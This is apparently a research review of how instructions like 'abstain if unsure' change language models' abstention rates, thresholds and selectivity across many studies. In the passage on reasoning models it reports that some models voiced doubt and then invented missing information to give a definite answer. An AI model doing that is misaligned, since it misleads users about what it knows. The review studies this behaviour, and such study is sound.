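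Moon supplies the model's confidence instead of measuring it. He shows the model its own earlier answer, tells it that the answer has, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, gives it the scoring rule and asks whether to give the answer or abstain. Repeating this with chances from 20% to 95% traces the curve directly. Replacing the scoring rule with "abstain if you are unsure" could show the threshold that phrase sets, but no published experiment appears to have done this.

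The method works only if the model relies on the chance stated in the prompt. OLMo 3 mostly did, but Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about equally on the stated chance and their own P(True). Some of the fitted thresholds are also unusable. When the prompt stated a threshold, Tulu 3's fitted thresholds were between 0.05 and 0.19, all below the lowest chance Moon tried. One version of OLMo 2 had a fitted threshold of 1.00 under every rule, but its curve was almost flat, and dividing by a slope that close to zero can produce almost any threshold.

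*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that don't require a curve. Policy consistency is the share of decisions to answer or abstain that fit the model's stated confidence and the penalty for errors. Normalized regret is zero when the decision fits, and otherwise the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold. If a model states 70% confidence and answers despite a threshold of 90%, the regret is 0.2.

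The two measures can give very different results. On very hard expert questions with high penalties, GPT-4.1 mini made the right decision only 15% of the time, but its average regret was 0.06. Its stated confidence averaged 91% and the thresholds ran from 91% to 99%, so in most of its wrong decisions its confidence was close to the threshold. Both measures need a known threshold. To estimate the threshold an uncertainty word sets, one could try every value and keep the one that matches the most decisions, much as Koriat and Goldsmith did with their students.

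### Did it decline the right questions?

Zong and colleagues measure selectivity by first letting the model answer or abstain, then requiring a best guess for every question it declined. This gives an answer to grade for every question. Their score is

$$J=\frac{\text{errors withheld}}{\text{all would-be errors}}+\frac{\text{correct answers given}}{\text{all would-be correct answers}}-1.$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong when it must answer them all. When allowed to abstain, it withholds 30 of the 40 wrong answers and gives 54 of the 60 right ones. Its score is the share of wrong answers withheld plus the share of right answers given, minus 1, which is 0.75 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.65. A model that withholds every wrong answer and gives every right one scores 1, and a model that withholds a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones scores below zero.

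If the model abstains on every question, it withholds all 40 errors but gives none of the 60 correct answers, so it scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If it answers every question, it also scores zero (0 + 1 − 1). Declining 30% of questions at random scores zero on average, because it withholds 30% of the errors and gives 70% of the correct answers (0.3 + 0.7 − 1).

A model can abstain on almost every question and still look successful if one measures only the accuracy of its answers. Zong and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and 12% of the answers it gave were wrong, the lowest error rate of any method they tried on that model. But it answered only 0.2% of the questions, and its selectivity score was 0.006.

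A model could get a high score without using its own confidence, by declining questions that look hard, such as those about obscure people. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) compares a game in which a model can leave a question to a teammate with a simpler one in which it can pass. The objective difficulty of a question predicted the model's choice better in the passing game, so the way abstention is offered may affect which cues a model relies on. Which cues the model uses hardly matters to a developer who only wants fewer errors, but it matters a lot for the claim that a phrase sets a confidence threshold.

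### Comparing at the same coverage

The selectivity score changes with the threshold, even when the model's confidence estimates stay the same. Take another invented model, with 100 questions at four levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Questions | Right if forced to answer | Wrong if forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 2 | 18 |

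With a threshold of 0.6, the model withholds 30 of its 38 errors and gives 52 of its 62 correct answers, for a score of 0.63. With a threshold of 0.9, it withholds 36 errors but gives only 38 correct answers. The score falls to 0.56, although the model's self-knowledge is no worse, and accuracy on the answered questions rises from 87% to 95%. So if one of two phrases makes the model answer fewer questions, neither the score nor accuracy on the answered questions can show which phrase makes it better at selecting what to answer.

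The solution is to compare accuracy at matched coverage, meaning with the same number of questions answered. Suppose that under "slightly unsure" the model answers 40 questions and gets 34 right, which is 85%, compared with 62% on all the questions. Choosing 40 questions at random would have given about 25 right answers, and choosing the 40 with the highest confidence would have given 38. So under this phrase the model chose questions better than chance but did not make full use of the confidence information it had.

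Moon summarizes this comparison as a single number called selection regret. If the model declined m questions, Moon finds the m questions with the lowest P(True), counts the correct answers in each set, and divides the difference by m. A regret of 0.07 means that for every 100 abstentions, the model lost about seven more correct answers than a cutoff on P(True) would have.

Matched comparisons need many answered questions. Under one of Moon's prompts, the models answered an average of 37 out of 500. Picking the same number of questions by P(True) gave accuracy 4 points higher, but the 95% interval ran from 5 points lower to 11 points higher.

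### Confidence and answers that change with the prompt

The order of the steps matters because the instruction can affect the model's confidence. *Causal Evidence* measured GPT-4o's confidence before the model had seen a threshold and again with the threshold in the prompt. For each measurement, it reports an index comparing how strongly abstention correlates with confidence and with the threshold. An index of 0 means the two correlations are equally strong, and 1 means only confidence matters. The index was 0.042 with the earlier confidence and 0.78 with the later one. A researcher who had only the later measurement might conclude that the threshold hardly mattered, because the confidence figures already included its effect.

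Part of this is probably arithmetic. The later confidence is the highest probability GPT-4o gave to any of the four real options when abstaining was a fifth, so a higher probability of abstaining leaves less for the other four.

Verbalized confidence may be less affected. Wang and colleagues asked models for it alongside the decision, and it stayed about the same even when the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100 points. But abstention hardly changed in their experiments either, so this is weak evidence about what happens when an instruction does change abstention.

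Measuring confidence first has its own drawback, because the model may change its answer when it sees the question again. In *Causal Evidence*, when GPT-4o was later allowed to abstain, its original answer was still its top choice among the options other than abstaining in 82% of trials. For DeepSeek's model, the figure was 92% on questions it answered and 67% on questions it declined. This is a problem for a selectivity score, because the score relies on forced answers to the declined questions, and those answers are the least stable.

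Zong and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the model's best guess after it abstains, but the model still gives the guess and its confidence after the instruction. One of their prompts also mentions in advance that a guess will be requested, which may make abstaining seem less final.

Researchers can at least check how much changes in the answers affect the results. Average selection regret was 0.068 in Moon's original analysis. It fell to 0.013 when Moon used only questions whose answer had stayed the same, and rose to 0.148 when Moon graded each reply on the answer it actually contained. Comparing the text of the replies doesn't show whether the answer changed, because a verbose model rarely words a reply the same way twice. For the released version of OLMo 3, none of the replies matched exactly.

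### Which replies count as abstentions

Measuring a threshold also requires a rule for what counts as abstaining, and different grading methods give different counts. Moon used a language model as the main grader and compared it with a simple program that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. Under a threshold of 75%, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence. The main grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions, although they contained no such declaration. Some of these had reached the length limit before giving an answer. For Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3, nearly every abstention was undeclared, so the program would have counted almost no abstentions.

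The main grader agreed with labels that Moon had checked by hand on 97% of a random sample of replies, compared with 84% for the program. The choice of grader also affects conclusions about selectivity. For the four model versions where Moon could compare the graders, the average selection regret against P(True) was 0.10 with the main grader and 0.30 with the program, though the program also judged correctness differently.

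Language-model graders don't all define abstention the same way. *AbstentionBench* (2025) adopted a language-model grader because the earlier method, measuring how similar a reply is to typical abstentions, missed too many forms of abstention. The grading prompt in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) doesn't count a reply as an abstention if it answers without enough caveats, so a heavily hedged answer could count as one. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which studies models that carry out tasks, found that its grader at first missed cases where the model blocked a risky step but completed the safe ones. After revisions, the grader disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 4 of 200 replies.

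A reply can abstain and still attempt an answer, so recording the two separately avoids forcing such replies into one category. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) does this in an experiment that pushes models toward abstaining by altering their internal activity. Qwen 3.5 abstained in 88% of its replies, but in 60% it also attempted an answer. Almost all of those mixed replies challenged an assumption in the question, so "partial abstention" doesn't necessarily mean that the model was unsure.

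Uncertainty words in an instruction can also affect the grading, because the model may repeat them in its reply. The phrases that Moon's program counts as abstentions include "unsure" and "not sure" but not "unlikely". If a model is told to abstain if unsure, it might reply "I'm unsure, but I think it was 1912", and the program would count that as an abstention. If the same model is told to answer only if likely to be correct, it might write "It's unlikely that I have this right, but 1912", and the program would count that as an answer. The two instructions would then appear to set different thresholds even though the model gave the same date both times.

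## How much does an instruction to abstain when unsure change a model's answers?

One sentence allowing a model to answer "I don't know" can make it decline between 30% and nearly all of the questions it would otherwise answer. Zong and colleagues used such a sentence as a baseline for their own, longer prompt. They tested three models on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions that includes many about obscure people and works. They compared a prompt that didn't mention abstaining with one that allowed "I don't know".

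| | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage without the sentence | 97% | 99.9% | 96% |
| Coverage with it | 29% | 70% | 0.2% |
| Wrong answers among those given, without it | 53% | 44% | 68% |
| Wrong answers among those given, with it | 22% | 32.5% | 12% |
| Share of would-be errors withheld | 88% | 47% | 100% |
| Share of would-be right answers withheld | 53% | 16% | 99% |
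| Selectivity score | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

Llama's 12% is based on only about 30 answers. The first column is also somewhat doubtful, because the appendix lists GPT-5 mini under the identifier for GPT-5.5.

Zong and colleagues describe this baseline as telling models to say "I don't know" when they are uncertain. The sentence in the prompt begins "If you truly don't know", which is a much narrower condition, because someone with a decent hunch is uncertain but still has some idea of the answer. Read literally, it means a model should abstain only when it has almost nothing to go on, yet GPT-5 mini declined more than half of the questions it would have answered correctly.

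Differences in knowledge can't explain much of the gap in coverage. The figures in the table imply that when the models have to answer every question, GPT-5 mini gets about 48% right and Gemini about 57%. That 9-point difference is much smaller than the 41-point gap in coverage.

Differences in confidence might explain more of the gap in coverage. When Zong and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence on the same questions, the calibration error was 17 points for GPT-5 mini and 39 for Gemini. Gemini was right 57% of the time, so an error of 39 points probably means it was close to certain of nearly everything. The two models could therefore interpret "don't know" the same way and still differ in coverage, because Gemini's confidence is seldom low enough for the instruction to apply. In either case, a developer who changes models gets a different abstention rate and can't tell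 from the rate which explanation is right.

Two of the models were better than chance at abstaining on questions they would have gotten wrong. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, and 22% of its answers were wrong. If it had picked the same number of questions at random, about 52% would have been wrong. Gemini's choices of which questions to answer were about as good as applying a cutoff to its stated confidence, which gave an error rate of 33% with the same share of questions answered.

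Whether the instruction to abstain when unsure is worth adding depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 mini gave 22.6 right answers and 6.4 wrong ones with the instruction, and Gemini gave 47.5 and 22.9. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, both models score better than they did without the instruction. If a wrong answer loses three times as many, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.75, GPT-5 mini scores about 3 points more than a model that never answers, and Gemini about 21 points less. At nine times as many, both would score better by never answering, and Llama did answer almost no questions.

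### Harder questions

The sentence worked much less well on SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of short factual questions. Llama answered none of them. GPT-5 mini answered 16% and was wrong on 82% of those, compared with 87% when the prompt didn't mention abstaining. The margin of error is 6 points, so this may not be an improvement. Gemini answered 62% of the questions, and its error rate fell from 73% to 67.5%.

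These results are hard to explain if GPT-5 mini's confidence estimates were accurate and it used the same threshold for every question. When a model with accurate confidence estimates answers only above some threshold, the share of its answers that are right must be higher than that threshold. GPT-5 mini's answers were right 78% of the time on PopQA and 18% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified. Either its confidence was far less accurate on the harder questions, or it applied a lower threshold to them. The first explanation seems more likely because models are so overconfident on short factual questions, but the experiment doesn't rule out the second.

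The instruction helped least on the questions where the models made the most errors, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use it as a safeguard.

### The same sentence with different neighbors

Zong and colleagues' own prompt, I-CALM, keeps the condition "If you truly don't know" and adds a request for a confidence rating, points for each kind of reply, and a short list of principles. With these additions, Gemini's coverage on PopQA hardly changed, at 71%, while GPT-5 mini's rose from 29% to 56% and Llama's from 0.2% to 45%. The phrase "truly don't know" therefore did not have a fixed effect on how often Llama abstained.

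They also removed the additions one at a time for GPT-5 mini.

| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong answers among those given | Selectivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without the points | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without the confidence request | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Coverage runs from 25% to 76%, even though the condition for abstaining is the same in every row. The confidence request has a surprisingly large effect, although it gives the model no reason to answer more often. Perhaps the model withholds fewer doubtful answers when it can give them a low confidence score instead.

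The principles include "Do not make assumptions without evidence" and an instruction to treat all topics with respect and humility. None of them contains an uncertainty word or a level of confidence. Adding them still lowered coverage by 12 percentage points, and most of the extra abstentions replaced answers that would have been wrong. Zong and colleagues then tested five models on three question sets. The version with the principles had the highest selectivity of the versions compared in 14 of the 15 combinations. For Gemini and Llama on PopQA, the principles helped more than the points did.

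A developer can make a model more cautious without mentioning how sure it should be. This complicates experiments on uncertainty words, because if a prompt with "unsure" also differs in general tone from a prompt with "slightly unsure", the tone alone could change the abstention rate.

### "Better to be safe than sorry"

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests a different verbal instruction and relates each decision to the model's confidence. The researchers first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and estimated their confidence from adjusted token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. They told the models to choose it if they didn't see "a clearly correct answer", adding that it's "better to be safe than sorry".

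| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained | Right among answers given | Effective threshold | Approximate selectivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% | 0.10 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 67.5% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% | 0.06 |

(The fourth column follows from the reported shares of right and wrong answers. The supplement gives slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen, which don't fit those shares.)

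The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. With the same wording, abstention rates ranged from 4% to 82% across models. Although DeepSeek and Qwen knew about the same number of answers, one abstained almost twice as often as the other.

The effective thresholds also differ widely, from 38% to 74% even without GPT-4o's 77%, which is hard to reconcile with the published coefficients. If "clearly correct" stands for a level of confidence, that level differs by 36 points between Gemma and DeepSeek, which is comparable to how much individual people differ on what "likely" means.

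These thresholds may not reflect the wording alone. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. If a model assigned a 20% chance to a question having no correct option, its 75% confidence in an answer would fall to 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. A threshold of 60% would then look like one of 75%. The warning could also have affected some models more than others.

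All four models shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as their confidence rose. For GPT-4o, 10 more points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. On the fitted curve, its abstention rate falls from 75% to 25% over a 45-point rise in confidence. A developer who assumes that "clearly correct" sets a sharp cutoff would therefore be wrong about a large part of the questions.

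The last column of the table is estimated by assuming that each model would have given the same answers as in the first test. On that assumption, GPT-4o withheld 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones. The models' decisions to abstain separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Their token probabilities did better, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75. Reducing a graded estimate to a yes-or-no decision always loses some information, but the gap suggests that the models also used the information poorly.

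Confidence still predicted abstention better than the other factors the researchers measured, which were the question's difficulty, topic and style, and how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other factor. This is good evidence that models don't abstain only on questions that look hard.

Confidence didn't fully explain abstention, though. The researchers recorded Gemma's internal activity just before it answered in the first test, when it couldn't yet abstain. This activity helped predict which questions Gemma would later decline, even after they accounted for its token probabilities and stated confidence. They don't know what the extra information is. It doesn't seem to be a better sense of which answers are right, because the part of the activity that predicted correctness didn't improve the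 predictions of abstention. An effective threshold calculated from either measure of confidence therefore leaves out part of what the model's decision depends on.

### Changing confidence and keeping the words

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other, so the researchers changed Gemma's internal activity directly, without changing the prompt.

The researchers first looked for a pattern of activity in Gemma that corresponded to high confidence. They picked 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 where it strongly preferred its best option to abstaining and 25 where the preference was weak. They averaged the activity for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, called a steering vector, is a list of numbers that they could add to the model's activity while it processed a new question, or subtract for the opposite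 effect. The vector was 3% of the usual size of the activity, and they multiplied it by up to 2.

On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 28% of the time without steering. At the strongest settings, steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7%. The researchers attribute about 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

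Calling this vector "confidence" is a problem because the researchers chose the two groups by comparing the best option with the abstention option, so the vector partly captures how close the model was to abstaining. We would therefore expect adding it to affect abstention. The 67% has a similar weakness because the shift of probability includes the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma abstains when that probability is the highest, so the supposed cause contains much of the effect. A vector made from the first test, in which the model couldn't abstain, would have been a better choice.

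The experiment shows that an instruction's wording doesn't determine the abstention rate by itself. With the same sentence about being safe rather than sorry, a small change to the model's internal state raised the rate from 7% to 66.5%. If other text in the prompt or a different topic shifts that internal state, the same phrase could have a different effective threshold.

It also shows that a model can become much more cautious with little gain in accuracy. Between the two extremes, the share of questions Gemma answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, but its accuracy on those questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, about half of the additional answers it withheld would have been right.

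### "Slightest suspicion" and "super confident"

An experiment on older models comes closer to comparing graded phrases. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested six models on Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions from PopQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU and a new set about the Carnatic music of southern India. One of the five options is always "I Don't Know/None of the above". That option is correct for half of the questions, because the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

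They compared three versions of each prompt:

- The standard version shows the option and doesn't tell the model when to use it.
- The cautionary version warns that errors could have extremely bad effects. It tells the model to abstain if it has "the slightest suspicion" that it might not know the answer.
- The extreme version repeats the warning and adds that the writer will go to prison if the model makes mistakes. It tells the model to answer only if it is "super confident", and to abstain if it is "unsure".

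The cautionary version raised abstention for every model on every set of questions. The extreme version often had less effect. These are the abstention rates on the MMLU questions when the models had to answer without explaining their reasoning, all rounded down:

| Model | Standard | Cautionary | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14% | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-4 32k | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 7% | 1% |
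| Mixtral 8x22B | 11% | 24% | 18% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8% | 31% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | 64% | 26% |

Across the three sets of questions, models abstained less often with the extreme version than with the cautionary one in 12 of 18 cases. Madhusudhan and colleagues think smaller models have trouble following the longer, more complicated instruction.

The wording might also explain the results. "Extreme" describes the pressure on the model, and the extreme version may not set the higher threshold. "The slightest suspicion" of not knowing should cover almost any doubt, much like "even slightly unsure". The extreme version starts with "super confident", which is about as strict, but then summarizes the rule as abstaining if "unsure", and in a later paragraph as abstaining if the model doesn't know. A model that gave most weight to those later, milder phrases would abstain less while still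 following the instruction reasonably well. On this reading, most of the results go in the direction you would expect from the wording.

The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right because the two versions differ in too many ways. Only one mentions prison. The extreme version also says that the question may need elaborate reasoning, which the model isn't allowed to write down. And since the option combines "I don't know" with "none of the above", a model could choose it after confidently ruling out all the other options. None of the experiments here compares "unsure" with "slightly unsure" or "completely certain" while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

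The same cautionary instruction clearly lowers some models' accuracy far more than others'. On MMLU, it made GPT-4 Turbo abstain on 39% of the questions without a right answer and only about 3% of those with one. Mistral 7B responded mostly by abstaining more often on all questions, with corresponding rates of 71% and 57%. Its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 47% to 27%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 77% to 75%.

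Other changes to the prompt affected abstention as much as the choice of clause did. When Madhusudhan and colleagues put five worked examples before the cautionary version, Mistral's abstention rate on MMLU fell from 64% to 32%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 21% to 22.5%. When they let GPT-4 Turbo reason step by step under the same clause, its rate rose to 33%. It also got better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It abstained on 59% of the unanswerable questions, up from 39%, and its accuracy on the answerable ones rose from 75% to 79%.

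### Reasoning models and missing information

Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 Turbo, but training a model to reason seems to have had the opposite effect. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer. Some rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. Others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much of a drug to give it at a stated dose per kilogram.

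The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of the questions that called for it. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training concentrates on. In some cases, a model expressed doubt in its reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer. Allowing longer reasoning generally improved accuracy and reduced abstention further.

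A likely cause is the way developers reward these models. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, published a version from each stage of its training. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, and it made the model worse at abstaining. If training rewards only correct final answers, it never rewards a model for declining, even when declining is the best reply.

The size of a model made almost no difference to how well it abstained. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. Models that answer more questions correctly don't reliably abstain better either. The more accurate models abstained better on mathematics problems with missing information, but tended to abstain less on questions about recent events.

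In *AbstentionBench*, a carefully written system prompt (a standing instruction that applies to a whole conversation) increased abstention. The researchers doubt that it addresses the underlying problem, which they take to be that models can't reason well about uncertainty. They found that reasoning models' doubt sometimes didn't affect their final answers. This gives some support to their view, because an instruction to abstain when unsure relies on doubt affecting the answer.

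The models in that benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and nearly all the models in the other experiments are older or smaller than today's best. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer ones, is a small model built for speed. Current frontier models may respond quite differently to the same instructions.

Doubt about a missing fact may also differ inside a model from doubt about a faulty question. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features that are active when a model correctly abstains, and others that are active when it correctly answers. They strengthened three abstention features and weakened three answering features while the model read its prompt. In LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, the intervention worked best when the question didn't fit the image or the options didn't fit the question, and less well when the question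 was fine but the right option was missing.

In the small text model Qwen3.5-2B, the same method helped most with mathematics problems and least with questions that require combining several facts. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal controls abstention. The text result is weak evidence for that, since they found the features using mathematics problems. The image result is more convincing, because the examples they used to find those features included questions with the right option removed. If they are right, "abstain if you are unsure" could set different effective thresholds for questions with missing information and for facts the model can't recall, even within a single model.

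## Is it the uncertainty word or the offer of "I don't know" that changes behaviour?

An instruction such as "If you are unsure, say 'I don't know'" states a condition for abstaining and gives the model a reply to use when the condition holds. If abstention rises after a developer adds the sentence, either part could be responsible. The model might use the reply more often simply because the prompt contains it, regardless of how unsure it is. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary one part while keeping the other fixed.

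### One added line against a higher threshold

Moon did both in a single experiment, with 500 short factual questions and 12 versions of small open models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, each at three stages of training). The condition was a rule that began "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", with 50% or 90% in other versions. The offer was a separate line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". Moon tried the line with each threshold and with no rule at all. These are the average abstention rates:

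| | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line that offers "I don't know" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, and no version's rate rose by more than 2.4 points. Without the line, raising the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should increase it.

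The "No rule" column is the most relevant to uncertainty words. There, the line alone raised abstention from 4% to 54%, although it gives no reason to abstain and mentions neither doubt nor knowledge. Adding a rule raised abstention by 15 to 20 points without the line and by almost 40 with it. So the models abstained more when told to abstain below some threshold, but the choice of threshold made little difference.

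A model that already declines 93% of the questions has little room to decline more, but Moon also tested other open models that abstained much less when the prompt included the line. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, Mistral 7B stayed at 50% and Granite 3.3 8B at 39%, while Phi-4 went from 38% to 41% and Qwen3-14B from 63% to 66%. The largest rise was 3.4 points, though all four models had plenty of room to abstain more. The 12 main versions also had room when the prompt left out the line, and their abstention fell.

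A flat rate could still be compliant if the model thought it had less than a 50% chance of being right on nearly every question. That would explain why the released version of OLMo 3 declined 97% of the questions with the line and a threshold of 0.5. But without the line, it answered 32% of the same questions at a threshold of 0.9. If it was following the threshold both times, it was over 90% confident in those answers without the line and below 50% in most of them with it. Either the line drastically lowered its confidence, or it wasn't comparing its confidence with the threshold. The second explanation is more plausible because the models in Moon's test barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated their chance of being right.

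The extra abstentions did mostly replace wrong answers, but they also replaced many right ones. With the line and a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 9% of the questions and got 84% of those right, compared with 47% when they had to answer everything. They therefore gave only about a sixth as many right answers.

### The same threshold in other words

Moon also reworded the rule while keeping the threshold at 0.75, and tested a prompt that simply allowed the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold. The table includes the two earlier prompts for comparison. Its middle column, which is not part of Moon's analysis, shows whether each prompt tells the model what to say when it declines to answer.

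| Prompt | Spells out a reply? | Average abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule, after "Keep your reply to a few words" | no | 9% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise "abstain" | no | 10% |
| Original rule | no | 20% |
| Answer only if more than 75% confident, with 0 points for "I don't know" and −3 for a mistake | yes | 24% |
| Reply "I don't know" if the chance of being right is below 75%, with points for each reply | yes | 35% |
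| "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'", with no threshold | yes | 55% |
| Original rule plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | yes | 91% |

Every prompt that spelled out a reply produced more abstention than every prompt that didn't. The "75% sure" prompt, the one most like an everyday uncertainty instruction, produced half as much abstention as the original rule and less than a fifth as much as the plain permission. The prompts also differ in other ways, such as whether they mention points, so the pattern is only suggestive.

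Two prompts that state the same threshold can produce very different results in a single model. OLMo 3 answered 93% of the questions when told to answer only if it was more than 75% sure, but only 2% when told to reply "I don't know" if its chance of being right was below 75%. (Both figures come from Moon's phrase-matching program, which may miss some abstentions.) A developer who tried only the first prompt would conclude that OLMo 3 ignores thresholds, while one who tried only the second would conclude that it is extremely cautious.

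The line with "I abstain" also restricts the format of the reply, and Moon's design can't fully separate the effect of that restriction from the effect of naming the reply. The other prompts suggest that naming matters more. Asking for a short reply lowered abstention from 20% to 9%, while the plain permission, which doesn't restrict the format, raised it to 55%. Asking for brevity can evidently discourage abstention, which is a concern for prompts like the one in AA-Omniscience.

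All of these models are small by current standards. The two largest that Moon tested, both 32B, also changed by less than one point when the prompt included the line.

### An option called "Cerulean"

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested the offer of "I don't know" without any instruction about when to use it. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 1,000 logic puzzles, each with a list of facts and a statement that the facts prove either true or false. Then they repeated the puzzles with "Unknown" as a third option, which was never correct.

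On the puzzles, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their overall accuracy fell from 79% to 59%. On four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, they chose an added "Unknown" option only about 2% of the time, and adding it lowered accuracy by about one point. Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. GPT-5.4 nano got 62% of the harder puzzles right without the option, but chose "Unknown" on 69% of them once it was added. On a multiple-choice reasoning test where it was right only 51% of the time, it chose "Unknown" on under 6% of questions. Labeling the puzzle options A, B and C made little difference.

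When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, the models chose "Cerulean" or "Triangular" almost as often. The difference was at most 6.2 points for any model and set of puzzles. In one response, the model explained that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that offering an extra option causes the abstention, whatever the option is called.

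Given their prompts, the experiment shows only that the label hardly matters when the rest of the prompt explains the option. The instruction above the options still asked whether the statement was "true, false, or undetermined", and only the label of the third option changed. A model that saw True, False and Cerulean could therefore easily work out what "Cerulean" stood for. The experiment doesn't show that a meaningless option would have the same effect. The multiple-choice prompts never mentioned undetermined answers, which may partly explain why models rarely chose "Unknown" there.

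### How much did the models know?

Ling and colleagues went back to the puzzles on which a model had chosen "Unknown" and made it choose between true and false. It was right about 66% of the time. This sounds as if the models knew two thirds of the answers they had withheld, but guessing would give 50%. If a model knows a share *a* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

$$a+\frac{1-a}{2}.$$

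The researchers calculate in an appendix that setting this to 0.66 gives *a* = 0.32, which means the models could work out about a third of the answers. Even that may be too high, because the follow-up prompt strongly hinted that "Unknown" was wrong by telling the model to pay more attention and that the puzzle could be reasoned out.

The original runs allow an estimate without the hint. If no puzzle switched between a right and a wrong answer when the option to abstain was added, then about 20 of the 34.5 percentage points of abstention replaced right answers and about 15 replaced wrong ones. That would mean the models had been right on about 57% of the puzzles they later abstained on. By the same formula, they could answer about 15% of those puzzles without guessing.

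On the same assumption, the models withheld 71% of the answers they would have got wrong and only 25% of those they would have got right. Their selectivity score was therefore 0.46, higher than GPT-5 mini's 0.35 with the "truly don't know" sentence in the previous section. Accuracy on the puzzles they still answered rose from 79% to 91%. If a right answer earns one point, the option raises the total score when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.35 points.

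These figures suggest that the prompt alone doesn't explain the abstentions. The models also chose "Unknown" on 85% of a separate set of puzzles that were undetermined, compared with 34.5% of the others. Offering "Unknown" clearly increased abstention, but the models were much more likely to choose it when they would otherwise have been wrong.

### Do logic puzzles tell us about factual questions?

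In a logic puzzle, "Unknown" can be a claim about the puzzle, that the facts neither prove nor disprove the statement. A model that misses a step and finds no proof will conclude that the answer is undetermined, perhaps with high confidence. When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had chosen "Unknown", their explanations cited the puzzle rather than their own ability in 95% to 100% of cases. The researchers treat this as a failure of self-knowledge, but the explanations could equally be accurate reports of mistaken conclusions.

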